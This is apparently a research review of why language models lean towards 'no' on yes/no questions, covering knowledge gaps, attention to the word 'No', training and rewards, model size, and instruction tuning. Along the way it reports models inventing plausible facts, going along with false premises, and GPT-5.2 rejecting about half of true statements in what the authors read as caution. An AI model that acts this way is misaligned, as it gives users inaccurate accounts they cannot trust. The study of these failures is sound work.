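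The label "no relevant knowledge" is a little too strong. GPT-4o declined to answer its 98 trivia questions when they were open-ended, but it picked the right option for about 86 of them in multiple choice. It apparently recognized many of the answers, so the group is better understood as questions on which the model's knowledge was too weak for it to commit to an answer. Some of the groups were also small, with one collection supplying only 32 such questions for Llama.

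### What context, "I don't know" and reasoning change

If missing knowledge causes the bias, supplying the knowledge should reduce it. The researchers tested this by adding a passage that contained the answer. In separate tests, they let the models reply "Unanswerable" or told them to reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought prompting). The table shows the results for questions on which the models had no relevant knowledge.

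| Model | Question only | With a passage | With an "Unanswerable" option | With chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.28 | 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.41 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.04 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.24 |

(These negative bias scores are also calculated from the paper's average deltas.)

Adding a passage that contained the answer removed about two-thirds or more of the bias in the three models that had one, but some bias remained. For example, Qwen first denied that Jan Francis played Penny in the British sitcom *Just Good Friends*, then answered "yes" when given a text about the programme. *Large Language Models are Skeptics*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers (Song, Yu and Yoon, 2024), also found that models judging statements against a given text wrongly answered "false" too often, and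 were more overconfident when they did. Missing knowledge can't fully explain errors about a text the model was given.

#### Replacing "no" with "I don't know"

The "Unanswerable" option provides the most direct evidence that a bare "no" can mean "I don't know". The researchers counted how many yes/no answers each model withdrew once it had this option. On questions it had no knowledge about, Qwen withdrew about 94% of its "no" answers but only 30 to 46% of its "yes" answers. GPT-4o withdrew 55 to 62% of its "no" answers and 34 to 44% of its "yes" answers. Llama and Mistral also withdrew "no" more readily than "yes". For example, Llama first answered "no" when asked whether a certain protein influences survival in colorectal cancer, then changed its answer to "Unanswerable".

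Where they had correct knowledge, GPT-4o withdrew only 7% of its correct "no" answers when given the option, but Qwen withdrew 60%. Qwen's near-zero score in the table is therefore partly due to its avoiding "no" in general. GPT-4o mostly kept the "no" answers it had grounds for, so its results are better evidence that the model had used "no" because it lacked a better option.

#### Reasoning its way to "no"

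The paper concludes that chain-of-thought generally amplifies negative bias. The negative bias score, which combines deltas from the yes/no and multiple-choice formats, rose in three of the four models, but only two of those three leaned further towards "no" in the yes/no format. GPT-4o's yes/no delta rose from 0.271 to 0.419 and Mistral's from 0.055 to 0.332. Qwen's fell slightly, from 0.830 to 0.793, and its score rose only because reasoning removed its lean in the multiple-choice format, where its delta fell from 0.264 to −0.030. Llama's lean towards "no" in the yes/no format also weakened.

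One of GPT-4o's answers shows how reasoning can lead to an unwarranted "no". When asked whether the author of the novel *Elizabeth and After* attended the University of Toronto, GPT-4o correctly answered "yes" without reasoning. With chain-of-thought, it identified the author as Matt Cohen, wrote that no widely available information indicated he had studied there, and answered "no". It treated a lack of evidence as evidence against the claim, although it had given the right answer when asked an open-ended question.

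### Attention to the word "No"

An earlier study looked for the source of the bias inside four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Yu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment*, focused on the instruction that precedes a yes/no question, such as "you MUST answer Yes or No". As the model processes the question, its attention heads can draw on the word "Yes" or the word "No" in this instruction. The negative attention score measures which word a head favours. If a position in the prompt gives "Yes" an attention weight of Y and "No" a weight of N, its contribution is:

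(Y + N) × log(N / Y)

A position that gives 0.1 of its attention to "Yes" and 0.3 to "No" contributes 0.4 × log 3, or about 0.44. Swapping the two weights gives −0.44, and equal weights give 0. A head's score is the sum of the contributions from the question onwards, and the model's score is the sum of its heads' scores.

Across 1,500 questions about general knowledge, arithmetic and logic, a higher score went with greater confidence in "no". The correlations ranged from 0.36 in Mistral to 0.63 in Gemma, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. Yu and colleagues also listed the 100 heads that most favoured "No" for each subject, and the lists overlapped by 74 to 80%. Heads that favour "No" on both arithmetic and general knowledge are unlikely to be responding to the facts in the question.

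The researchers then retrained these heads on questions that the model could answer in open-ended form but had wrongly answered with "no". Retraining random heads worked less well, which suggests that the selected heads matter. But retraining the selected heads did little to improve Mistral's accuracy on grade-school arithmetic.

| Mistral 7B on arithmetic | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Said "yes" when the answer was "yes" | 16% | 78% |
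| Said "yes" when the answer was "no" | about 15% | about 75% |
| Overall accuracy | 50.1% | 51.2% |

(The middle row is a calculation from the precision and recall that the paper reports.)

Retraining changed Mistral's usual answer from "no" to "yes" when it couldn't do the arithmetic, but its accuracy stayed close to chance. The same method helped more on multi-step factual questions, where the models had more relevant knowledge, and raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 72.0% to 75.7%.

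*A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* tested whether these scores depend on knowledge. Qwen's average score per word was 0.69 for questions it had correct knowledge about and 0.98 for questions it had no knowledge about. Llama's barely changed, from 5.88 to 5.71, even though its negative bias score nearly tripled. Something other than increased attention to "No" must explain why Llama's bias is stronger when its knowledge is weak.

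### Models and questions that break the pattern

In Braun's study of legal texts, the rise of 31 to 203% in negative answers depends heavily on the neutral English questions used for comparison, which had a strong bias. These questions always named the positive option first, as in "valid" or "void". The negative option was correct in about half the cases, but most of the models chose the positive one far too often.

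| Model | Negative answers, neutral | Negative answers, yes/no | Accuracy, neutral | Accuracy, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 41% | 61% | 73% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20% | 62% | 58% | 80% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12% | 29% | 59% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 63% | 84% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% | 68% | 81% |

(These figures are calculated from the detailed English results that Braun reports.)

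Mistral had the 203% increase, and its accuracy rose by 22 percentage points, so much of the increase corrected its earlier lean towards the positive option. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma still gave the negative answer less than half the time after the change. The other three models gave it 62 to 63% of the time, which is a much smaller lean towards "no" than the headline figures suggest. In German and Polish, Braun found no clear pattern. GPT-4o, for instance, gave the negative answer 24% less often in German when the question changed to yes/no.

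Bhatt and Ivanova found in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (2025) that the same model can be biased toward "yes" or toward "no". They tested 16 open-weight models from four families (Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo) and measured bias as the number of "yes" answers minus the number of "no" answers, divided by the number of questions. When half the correct answers are "yes", this equals delta with the sign reversed, so the model that always answers "no" scores −1.

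One set of questions tested stored knowledge, such as whether an iguana or a trolley basks in the sun. The other supplied the relevant information, as in "Chao is making Yan's job easier. Is Chao helping Yan?" Without worked examples, all four model families leaned towards "yes" on the stored-knowledge questions, but MPT, Qwen and OLMo switched to "no" when the prompt supplied the information. If models said "no" mainly because they lacked stored facts, the opposite pattern would be more likely. However, the stored-knowledge questions were easy, so the models may seldom have lacked the facts. Adding two worked examples reversed the preference in some cases, with MPT moving from "yes" to "no" on the stored-knowledge questions.

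Bhatt and Ivanova also tried to cancel the bias in two ways. The simpler method measured how strongly a model favours "yes" or "no" when given no question, then subtracted that preference from its answers. This reversed the average bias in three of the four combinations of question set and prompt, and removed only about 56% of it in the fourth. The other method estimated the preference from similar questions and brought the bias close to zero. These models therefore don't have one fixed preference that applies to every question.

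All the models tested in *RBCorr* (2026) leaned moderately towards "no" on yes/no questions. The direction of the lean may thus be fairly consistent across models given the same questions and prompts, even though it varies between experiments.

### A shortcut, a favoured word or learned caution

Three explanations could account for these results. A model may have learned to reject claims when its knowledge is weak. It may favour the word "no" whatever the answer means. Or its training may have taught it that "no" is the cautious reply. The third explanation describes how a habit arises, so it could be true alongside either of the others.

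#### Rejecting the claim or favouring the word

Changing the answer format while keeping the meaning can help distinguish a tendency to reject claims from a preference for the word "no". *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* tested a format in which the model answered with a letter, "(A) Yes" or "(B) No". This usually reduced the lean towards the negative answer and improved accuracy, except in Mistral. The question and the meaning of the options hadn't changed, so a tendency to reject claims can't explain the difference.

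A preference for one word can't explain all of these answers either. When Ye and colleagues tested models on invented things, GPT-3.5 rejected statements however the question was worded, while BLOOMZ favoured the word "no". A single model may well have both habits.

Recent models differ in the same way. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) asked ten commercial models about moral dilemmas, varying whether the question used "approve" or "oppose", which answer came first, and whether the answers were words or neutral labels. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of −0.70 towards the word "no" and almost no bias towards either verdict. GPT-5.6 Luna had almost no bias towards either word, but a bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict. Missing facts are unlikely to explain these biases, because each prompt described the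 whole dilemma.

#### Why weak knowledge could expose a fixed preference

A constant preference for "no" could also explain why models answer "no" when they lack knowledge, so this link is weaker evidence than it seems that they use rejection as a shortcut. Suppose a positive score favours "yes", a negative score favours "no", and the preference always subtracts 2. If missing knowledge leaves the score at 0, the preference lowers it to -2, which favours "no".

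| Question | Support from the model's knowledge | After the preference for "no" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, answer "yes" | 5 | 3 | "Yes", right |
| Known, answer "no" | −5 | −7 | "No", right |
| Barely known, answer "yes" | 0.5 | −1.5 | "No", wrong |
| Barely known, answer "no" | −0.5 | −2.5 | "No", right |

Delta is 0 for the known questions and 1 for the barely known ones, although the preference for answering no is the same size for both. Adding a passage that contains the answer would increase the support and remove the error, as it did in the experiments.

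To show that ignorance itself triggers the "no", researchers would have to show that the preference for "no" grows as knowledge weakens. The attention scores give mixed evidence. Llama's were almost the same whether or not it had the knowledge, which fits a fixed preference, while Qwen's were higher when it lacked the knowledge, which fits a shortcut. Neither result is conclusive, because these scores correlate only moderately with a model's confidence in "no". GPT-4o's answer about Matt Cohen is clearer evidence because the model gave its lack of information as the reason, but this is a single example that the researchers chose to illustrate a failure.

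#### How training could create the habit

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, provide causal evidence that a model can learn a default response to questions it can't answer. They trained copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In one version, the right answers to unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, half were B and half were C. On new questions, both copies tended to choose the right letter when the subject was familiar. As the subjects became less familiar, the second copy increasingly guessed B or C.

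A model can't learn the right answer to each unfamiliar training question from facts it already has, but it can reduce its errors by learning which answers such questions usually have. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess". They found the same effect in models trained to judge whether an answer was correct. These models learned to judge unfamiliar answers as false if the unfamiliar training examples were all false, and as true if they were all true.

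Rewards can also determine a model's default response to unfamiliar questions. In another experiment, a model gained 2 points for a right answer and lost 3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options earned an average of ¼ × 2 − ¾ × 3 = −1.75 points. The model learned to guess when it also lost 3 points for abstaining, but it learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions when there was no penalty for doing so.

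By the same logic, a model would learn to answer "no" to unfamiliar yes/no questions if "no" was usually the right answer during training, or if training penalized a wrong "yes" more than a wrong "no". This could also explain why the direction of the bias varies, since developers use different training data and rewards. Kang and colleagues did not examine the training of commercial chatbots, so their experiments show that this cause is possible, but not that it produced the bias in GPT-4o or Qwen.

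The moral questions offer some evidence about real chatbots. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* that most of the models they tested were biased towards "no", so their advice could reverse with the wording of the question. They traced this to the training that turns a model into a chatbot. 404 Media reported that people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points depending on whether they were asked if it was wrong to do something or wrong not to do it, while four models' answers differed by between 9.8 and 33.7 points. Declining to endorse either course could be a form of learned caution. However, Bhatt and Ivanova found less yes/no bias on average in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions, so such training doesn't always have this effect.

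There is strong evidence that the answer format affects which answer several models prefer, because experiments changed the format and kept the question the same. The evidence that this preference matters more when a model's knowledge is weak is also fairly strong. It is much less certain whether lack of knowledge triggers a separate habit of rejecting claims, and whether training models to be cautious created that habit.

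### Applying this to false premises, stories and "not"

The main experiments on negative bias did not use questions built on false premises or place questions inside a story. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, most questions whose correct answer was "no" were about real people and things but suggested a wrong answer. The following predictions are therefore inferences from its results.

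The bias toward "no" should be strongest for unverifiable premises. Nobody can verify whether Cleopatra's sneeze startled her tutor, so a model with this bias would probably answer "no" if forced to choose between "yes" and "no". Chain-of-thought might make this worse if the model reasons that no record mentions a sneeze and treats the missing record as a denial. Letting the model answer "I don't know" should help.

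A model that knows when Bell patented the telephone has a good reason to answer "no" to a question about Napoleon's telephone, but a model without that knowledge may give the same answer. A correct "no" is therefore weaker evidence that a model checked the premise if the model has a strong bias toward answering "no".

The effect of a story should depend on whether the prompt includes it. If the prompt includes a story saying that the telephone rang at dawn, the model should become more willing to answer "yes", as it did with the passages that reduced the bias. If the prompt mentions an invented thing without supplying a story, the model lacks the information to answer, so the bias should be strong. GPT-4's automatic "no" to many of Ye and colleagues' questions about invented things only partly fits this prediction, because those prompts contained the information needed. Unfamiliar names may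 therefore trigger a "no" even when the model has the facts it needs.

Some negated questions can distinguish a tendency to reject unsupported claims from a tendency to answer "no". If a model is asked "Is it false that Cleopatra sneezed on her tenth birthday?", the first tendency should produce "yes" and the second "no". The simpler wording "Did Cleopatra not sneeze on her tenth birthday?" can't distinguish them, because "no" can also mean that she did not sneeze.

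## Model size, age and instruction tuning

Some of the clearest cases of a model answering "no" to nearly everything come from small or old models, such as LLaMA-7B on invented sports. This suggests that small and old models default to "no" while newer ones do not. The claim is hard to test because a 2026 chatbot usually differs from a 2023 model in size, generation and training. A fair test changes only one of these, by comparing different sizes within a family, a base model with its tuned version, or successive generations at a similar size.

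### Small and large models in one family

The best evidence for the claim comes from *RBCorr*, released in February 2026. Bhatt and Ivanova tested 12 models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of a smaller and a larger model from each of three families (Falcon 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1). The roughly 6,600 yes/no questions covered arithmetic, short passages, properties of things and everyday situations, and "yes" was the correct answer to half of them. When the prompt included two worked examples, all 12 models leaned moderately towards "no". The larger model in a pair usually split its answers more evenly between "yes" and "no" than the smaller one.

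Hasan and colleagues found no such general lean when they asked 29 models what follows from words like "probably" and "might". For example, if Savir will probably be at a party, it follows that he might be there, so the correct answer is "yes". The reverse question asks whether he will probably be there if he might be, and the correct answer is "no". The table shows each model's accuracy on questions with the answer "yes" minus its accuracy on those with the answer "no", so a positive number means a lean towards "yes".

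| Family | Lean on questions without negation, smallest model to largest |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M: +0.18; 1B: +0.87; 4B: +0.32; 12B: +0.36; 27B: +0.20 |
| Gemma 4 | E2B: −0.54; E4B: −0.02; 12B: +0.23; 31B: 0.00 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.6B: +0.97; 1.7B: +0.70; 4B: −0.52; 8B: +0.54; 14B: −0.26; 32B: −0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7B: +0.42; 14B: +0.77; 32B: +0.60 |

(These figures are calculated from the accuracies in the paper. M stands for million parameters and B for billion.)

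The smallest Qwen 3 model said "yes" to almost everything. Larger models in the Gemma and Qwen families tended to have weaker preferences, but neither family improved steadily with size. Some of the irregularities may come from the test. The researchers forced Qwen 3 4B to choose between "yes" and "no" because it otherwise ignored the required format in up to 96% of its answers. They also turned off the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 normally writes before answering.

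Gemma 3 12B and 27B appear in both studies. They leaned towards "no" in *RBCorr* but towards "yes" on these questions, so the direction of the lean depends on the questions and the prompt as well as the model. Larger models can lean further towards "no" than smaller ones. On Braun's legal yes/no questions, Llama 3.3 70B gave the negative answer more often than Llama 3.1 8B. Small models do not always default to "no". Minerva, which has 7 billion parameters, usually went along with the false presuppositions in Davide and Collovà's questions.

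### When larger models did worse

In the early 2020s, some researchers found that larger models gave worse answers to certain questions. In *Beyond Positive Scaling*, Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) built NeQA, a test of 1,718 negated questions with two options each. In one, the question is what a child does not want, and the options are "love" and "marriage" (the right answer). They tested four families of commercial models, including GPT-3.

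The effect of model size depended on the prompt. When the prompt contained only the question, three of the four families got worse as the models got larger (inverse scaling). With stronger prompts or more capable families, accuracy fell and then rose with size (U-shaped scaling), or rose throughout (positive scaling). All four families showed positive scaling when the prompt included worked examples with reasoning. But these examples demonstrated how to answer the question without "not" and then pick the other option, so they supplied the rule for handling negation that the test was meant to check for.

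Zhang and colleagues explain the three patterns by separating two skills, answering the plain question and noticing that "not" changes it. Suppose a model answers a share p of the plain questions correctly and takes account of "not" in a share r of the negated ones. If it repeats its plain answer in the rest, then:

accuracy with "not" = r × p + (1 − r) × (1 − p)

| Made-up model | Plain questions right (p) | Takes account of "not" (r) | Accuracy with "not" |
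|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 55% | 5% | 46% |
| Medium | 80% | 10% | 26% |
| Large | 95% | 90% | 86% |

The medium model does worst on negated questions because it usually answers the plain version correctly and then gives the same answer to the negated one. The small model does better only because it is close to guessing. Accuracy on plain questions rose fairly steadily with size, while the ability to tell negated questions from plain ones stayed low and then improved sharply. The 100 test questions came from a pool where larger models clearly did better on the plain versions, which makes the decline on negated questions easier to see.

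The models in NeQA chose between lettered options, so a preference for the word "no" cannot explain the results. Large models have done better in more recent tests. In Yoon and colleagues' 2026 test, the largest Gemma 3 model repeated its original answer after "not" was added much less often than the smallest did, although GPT-5.6 Luna still repeated its answer about half the time.

#### Repeating popular falsehoods

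For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. In most of the model families they tested, the largest models were the least truthful. For example, they asked GPT-3 models of four sizes what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest model's answer defined a mirror and added that you can't see anything if you smash it, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The best combination of model and prompt gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person.

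The researchers suggest that larger models learn their training text more thoroughly, including its misconceptions. The scoring also favoured smaller models, which gave less informative answers, because it counted replies such as "No comment" as truthful. A model that always gave that reply would have had a perfect truthfulness score. But the scoring can't fully explain the difference, because larger models also did worse in a multiple-choice version. For example, GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was 12% less truthful than a related model with 125 million.

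The test was also somewhat biased against the largest GPT-3 model, because Lin and colleagues discarded questions that it consistently answered correctly. This left 437 questions, and they used what they had learned to write 380 more. The trend also appeared in other model families, so this selection is unlikely to account for all of it.

The trend has not held for later models given multiple-choice questions. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, tested 95 open models with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters on ten sets of questions, one with 714 questions from TruthfulQA. Accuracy rose sharply with size, and the general pattern was the same in each set. Some of the improvement on TruthfulQA may come from models having already seen its questions, which have been public since 2021.

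### From repetition to invention

A larger model that says "no" less often may know more, or it may just respond differently when it doesn't know the answer. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, studied this fallback behaviour by asking models for more facts than they could supply. One prompt began a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, although there are only five. Small Pythia models soon repeated items already on their lists. Larger ones gave more correct answers and repeated themselves less, but they also invented more.

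The same change occurred as Pythia-6.9B was trained. After training on 2 to 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), it mostly repeated itself. With more training, it produced more correct facts and more invented ones. When the researchers didn't ask for a particular number of items, larger Pythia models still repeated fewer items than smaller ones (9.7 versus 16.4) and invented more (6.2 versus 2.9).

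Another prompt began a list of 25 manga by Haru Tanemura, an artist who does not exist. On prompts of this kind, Pythia models with under a billion parameters invented about 15% of the items, while larger models invented over 30%. None abstained, which is less surprising given that these were base models continuing a numbered list. The researchers also showed base models three examples in which a list ended and a new one began. Llama 2 and Llama 3 then changed the subject much more often, but Pythia and OLMo still invented over seven items per list on average.

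This could explain how larger models might come to invent a plausible answer instead of saying "no". A bare "no", like repetition, requires no new details. Suppose a user asks whether Haru Tanemura's best-known manga won a prize. A small model may say "no", while a larger one that has learned what manga titles and prizes usually sound like may name a title, a prize and a year. Both answers rest on the premise that Tanemura is an artist, but the larger model doesn't seem biased towards "no", and its error is harder to spot.

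Ivgi and colleagues did not count no-answers, so their experiments don't show that this replacement happens. The replacement is also less likely when the model must answer with one word. But telling a model to answer only if it knows the answer doesn't reliably prevent invention. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes an advanced open model that was given this instruction and still produced three different wrong dates in three attempts. Size alone doesn't determine how often a model invents answers. In Pandey and colleagues' audit, Apple's on-device model invented answers far more often than other small models.

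### Base and instruction-tuned versions

*RBCorr* found that tuned models usually have less response bias than their base models. It measures bias as the distance between the distribution of the model's answers and that of the correct answers. When half the correct answers are "yes", this is the gap between the share of "no" answers and 50%. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with the bias converted back into a share of "no" answers.

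| Questions about | "No" answers, base | "No" answers, tuned | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 70% | 66% | 74.2% | 78.8% |
| Short passages | 91% | 63% | 59.0% | 86.6% |
| Properties of things | 69% | 54% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
| Everyday situations | 81% | 62% | 65.9% | 75.0% |

(The shares assume that the model favoured "no" in every case, as the paper's general description suggests.)

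On short passages, the base model comes close to the collapse that the claim describes, but it can still tell right answers from wrong ones. Bhatt and Ivanova took 100 questions with known answers, calculated the average log-probability (a measure of how likely the model finds a word) for "yes" and "no", and subtracted these averages from the model's scores on other questions. This removes a constant preference for either word. The base model's accuracy on short passages rose to 87.9%, almost the same as the tuned model's 88.7% after the same correction. On arithmetic, the corrected base model scored slightly higher, at 86.6% against 84.6%.

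For these questions, then, most of the benefit of tuning came from a more balanced choice between the two words. A correction calculated for one model kept at least 80% of its benefit when applied to another in only about one case in ten, and transfers between prompt formats did no better. A base model's bias toward one word on one prompt is therefore a poor guide to its bias on another.

#### A "no" that tuning adds

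Instruction tuning can also increase how often a model answers "no" to questions on a particular subject. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) asked OLMo 2 1B about its own inner life at successive stages of training. Whether a model is conscious cannot be verified, at least for now. Supervised fine-tuning trained OLMo on sample conversations, and preference optimization then trained it towards the better of two replies. The released model went through one more stage of training.

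| Stage | Denied an inner life | Claimed one | Denied it after the prompt said it had none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.2% | 30.0% | 53.6% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 44.0% | 25.2% | 96.0% |
| After preference optimization | 61.2% | 12.4% | 92.0% |
| Released model | 58.8% | 8.0% | 92.0% |

The tuned models were much more likely than the base model to go along with a premise in the prompt (last column). They also hardly ever abstained. Šekrst classed 12 of the released model's 1,250 answers as expressing uncertainty, although the count covers only the first 300 characters of each.

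These denials probably come from the sample conversations rather than a general tendency to answer "no". The phrase "as an AI language model" appears about 2,664 times per billion tokens in the fine-tuning text, but only 0.28 times per billion in a close match for the text used to train the base model. The base model could already write as an AI, but 74% of its first-person statements as an AI came when the prompt asked it to continue a story about a chatbot, whereas the tuned model made such statements without that kind of prompt.

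In Ivgi and colleagues' experiments, tuned models generally repeated themselves less and invented more facts than their base versions. Nearly all of them invented more when told to list only facts they were sure of. Llama 3 70B was an exception, with its tuned version often stopping early or changing the subject, although the share of inventions among the facts it did give rose slightly.

### How prompts confound the comparison

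A base model may give no usable answer to a yes/no question. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reports that base models gave invalid responses much more often than tuned models did on tasks with fixed answers. Counting these responses as wrong makes them look like gaps in the model's knowledge. *RBCorr* avoids this by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no", but even the more probable word may be one the model would seldom have written.

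*ListQA* (2026), a test in which models list facts, gives worked examples to base models but not to tuned ones, to show the base models what kind of answer to give. Without the examples, a base model that didn't follow the format would seem to lack the facts. But any difference between base and tuned models' results could come from the examples instead of the tuning.

Examples also show a model which answers are expected. Earlier work cited by Hasan and colleagues found that models favour answers that appear often or late in the examples. In *RBCorr*, the two examples were a "no" followed by a "yes", so copying the last answer would have produced a lean towards "yes". The lean towards "no" therefore needs another explanation.

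Giving base and tuned models the same prompt can also bias the comparison. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) had both kinds of model complete passages, then retested 21 tuned models with questions in their usual chat format because the original method might have put them at a disadvantage. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), three worked examples raised the accuracy of the base version of Gemma 2 9B by 20 to 54 percentage points, but at most 22% of its answers followed the required step-by-step format. The paper could not separate the effect of tuning from that of the format.

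A better design is to test both models with and without a chat template, as *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) does. A chat template adds hidden markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Šekrst found that the released OLMo model, with the same parameters, claimed an inner life in 32.4% of its answers to the plain questions without the template and 8.0% with it.

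The test format also affects comparisons between small and large models. Besides asking questions directly, Bondielli and colleagues turned each possible answer into a statement and checked which one the model gave the highest probability. By this measure, accuracy rose only slowly with size and changed little with instruction tuning. Small models often did better at ranking statements than at answering questions, while large models did much better at answering. So a small model's wrong "no" may partly reflect difficulty with the question format. Ranking can also mislead, since a model may give a statement a higher probability just because it is worded more naturally.

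### Older and newer generations

Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 allow a rough comparison between generations because each includes a 12-billion-parameter model and a somewhat larger one. The table shows how these models and three recent commercial models did on Hasan and colleagues' questions. The negated questions used wording such as "Is it false that...?"

| Model | Accuracy | Lean without negation | Lean with negation |
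|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5% | +0.36 | −0.40 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 76.4% | +0.23 | −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.8% | +0.20 | −0.14 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.8% | 0.00 | −0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.1% | +0.35 | −0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.6% | +0.02 | −0.51 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 65.6% | −0.22 | −0.47 |

(The leans are again calculated from the accuracies in the paper.)

The newer Gemma models were more accurate and had weaker preferences on questions without negation, but they leaned further towards "no" on negated ones. The smallest models changed in the opposite direction to the one claimed. Gemma 3 models with up to 4 billion parameters leaned towards "yes", while the smallest Gemma 4 model leaned strongly towards "no".

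Part of the lean on negated questions seems to come from the answer key. If Savir might be at the party, is it false that Savir will probably be there? The key's answer is "yes", but "might" leaves the matter open, so a model could reasonably answer "no" to mean that nobody has shown the claim to be false. This problem disappears when the model is asked whether drawing the conclusion is "valid" or "invalid". With that wording, Gemma 4 31B's accuracy rounded to 100%.

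The word "not" reversed some models' preferences. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "yes" to 10% of questions beginning "Is it incorrect" or "Is it invalid", but to 66% of those beginning "Is it not correct" or "Is it not valid". For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 24% and 85%. The two wordings literally mean the same thing, but people can hear "Is it not correct that...?" as a request for agreement. These models may have interpreted it that way, which would be wrong according to the answer key but not necessarily in conversation.

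Other recent tests, such as Huang's on moral dilemmas, also find biases in both directions. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) reports that models leaned towards "yes" when they answered questions about a sentence while doing a second task.

#### A recent model that denies true claims

GPT-5.2, a recent commercial model, can still reject far too many statements. *On the difficulty of producing good linguistic lies* (Catalán Gris and Gerdes, 2026) pairs each of 235 true statements from research articles on syntax with a false one. For example, one true statement is that all intransitive verbs in Warlpiri, an Australian language, combine with an absolutive subject. The false version replaces "absolutive" with "ergative".

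| How GPT-5.2 received the statements | False statements rejected | True statements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 92.3% | 52.0% |
| One at a time, with false versions made by adding "not" | 89.0% | 51.5% |
| In lists of ten | 80.9% | 68.5% |

GPT-5.2 denied about 48% of true statements when it judged statements one at a time. Testing it only on false statements would have made it seem to know the subject very well. It still accepted true statements much more often than false ones.

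The researchers attribute the denials more to caution than to lack of knowledge. In the results for lists, the model accepted about 16 points more of the true statements but also 11 points more of the false ones, which supports the idea that its threshold for accepting a claim can move. Missing knowledge probably contributed too, since many of the statements are specialised findings. The prompt required a verdict of true or false, so the model could report low confidence but could not abstain, and it may sometimes have answered "false" when it did not know.

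The model had to label statements true or false, so a preference for the word "no" can't explain the result. The result also doesn't show that newer models have become more cautious, because the experiment included no earlier version of GPT.

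## How to tell premise-checking from a habit of saying no

If a model answers "no" to "Did Napoleon's telephone ring on the morning of Waterloo?", the answer may mean that the telephone didn't ring or that Napoleon had no telephone. It may also reflect uncertainty or just a bias towards the word "no". Researchers can distinguish these explanations by varying the question and seeing which answers change.

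| Variation | Example | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Matched control | Did Napoleon's artillery fire on the day of Waterloo? | Answering "no" to everything |
| Reversed question | Is it false that Napoleon's telephone rang that morning? | A preference for the word "no" |
| Swapped options | "Answer no or yes" instead of "Answer yes or no" | A preference for the first or last option |
| Neutral labels | "Answer A for yes or B for no", then the other way round | A preference for the word "no" that the reversed question failed to reveal |
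| Abstention option | "Answer yes, no or I don't know" | "No" standing in for "I don't know" |
| Follow-up | What, if anything, is wrong with the question? | Denying that the telephone rang while accepting that it existed |

The test needs many controls with true premises. Minerva, the model that Davide and Collovà tested, got all 20 controls right, which rules out blanket caution. But a model that wrongly challenged 14% of true premises would have about a 5% chance of doing the same. Some controls should be about obscure facts. A model that rejects whatever it can't confirm will answer "no" about the telephone and "yes" to the reversed question, just as a premise-checker would. Only a true premise that the model barely knows will reveal the difference.

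A model that checks premises should still reject the telephone premise when it is allowed to abstain, but it should answer "I don't know" about Cleopatra's sneeze. Leaving out the option to abstain can badly distort the results. GPT-4o, for example, withdrew many "no" answers once it could abstain.

The follow-up should come last, after the controls. It prompts the model to look for a fault, so the model may identify the missing telephone only then, or invent a fault in the question about artillery. A good reply shows that the model can identify the false premise, but not that it did so before it answered "no". The evidence is stronger if the model mentions the telephone unprompted when answering in its own words.

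### Separating the verdict, the word and the position

The most thorough experiment of this kind is Huang's study of 20 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted dying and taking from some people to help others. In each dilemma, one course of action does harm or breaks a moral rule for the greater good, and the other follows the rule. Huang collected 1.35 million answers from ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, in 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Huang left two dilemmas about vets out of the main comparisons because some models refused to answer them.

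Huang changed features of the question that should make no logical difference, always in balanced pairs. One pair asks "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" about the same course of action, with every other word the same. Let p₊ be how often the model endorses the course when "yes" endorses it, and p₋ how often it does so when "no" endorses it. Then:

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

bias = p₊ − p₋

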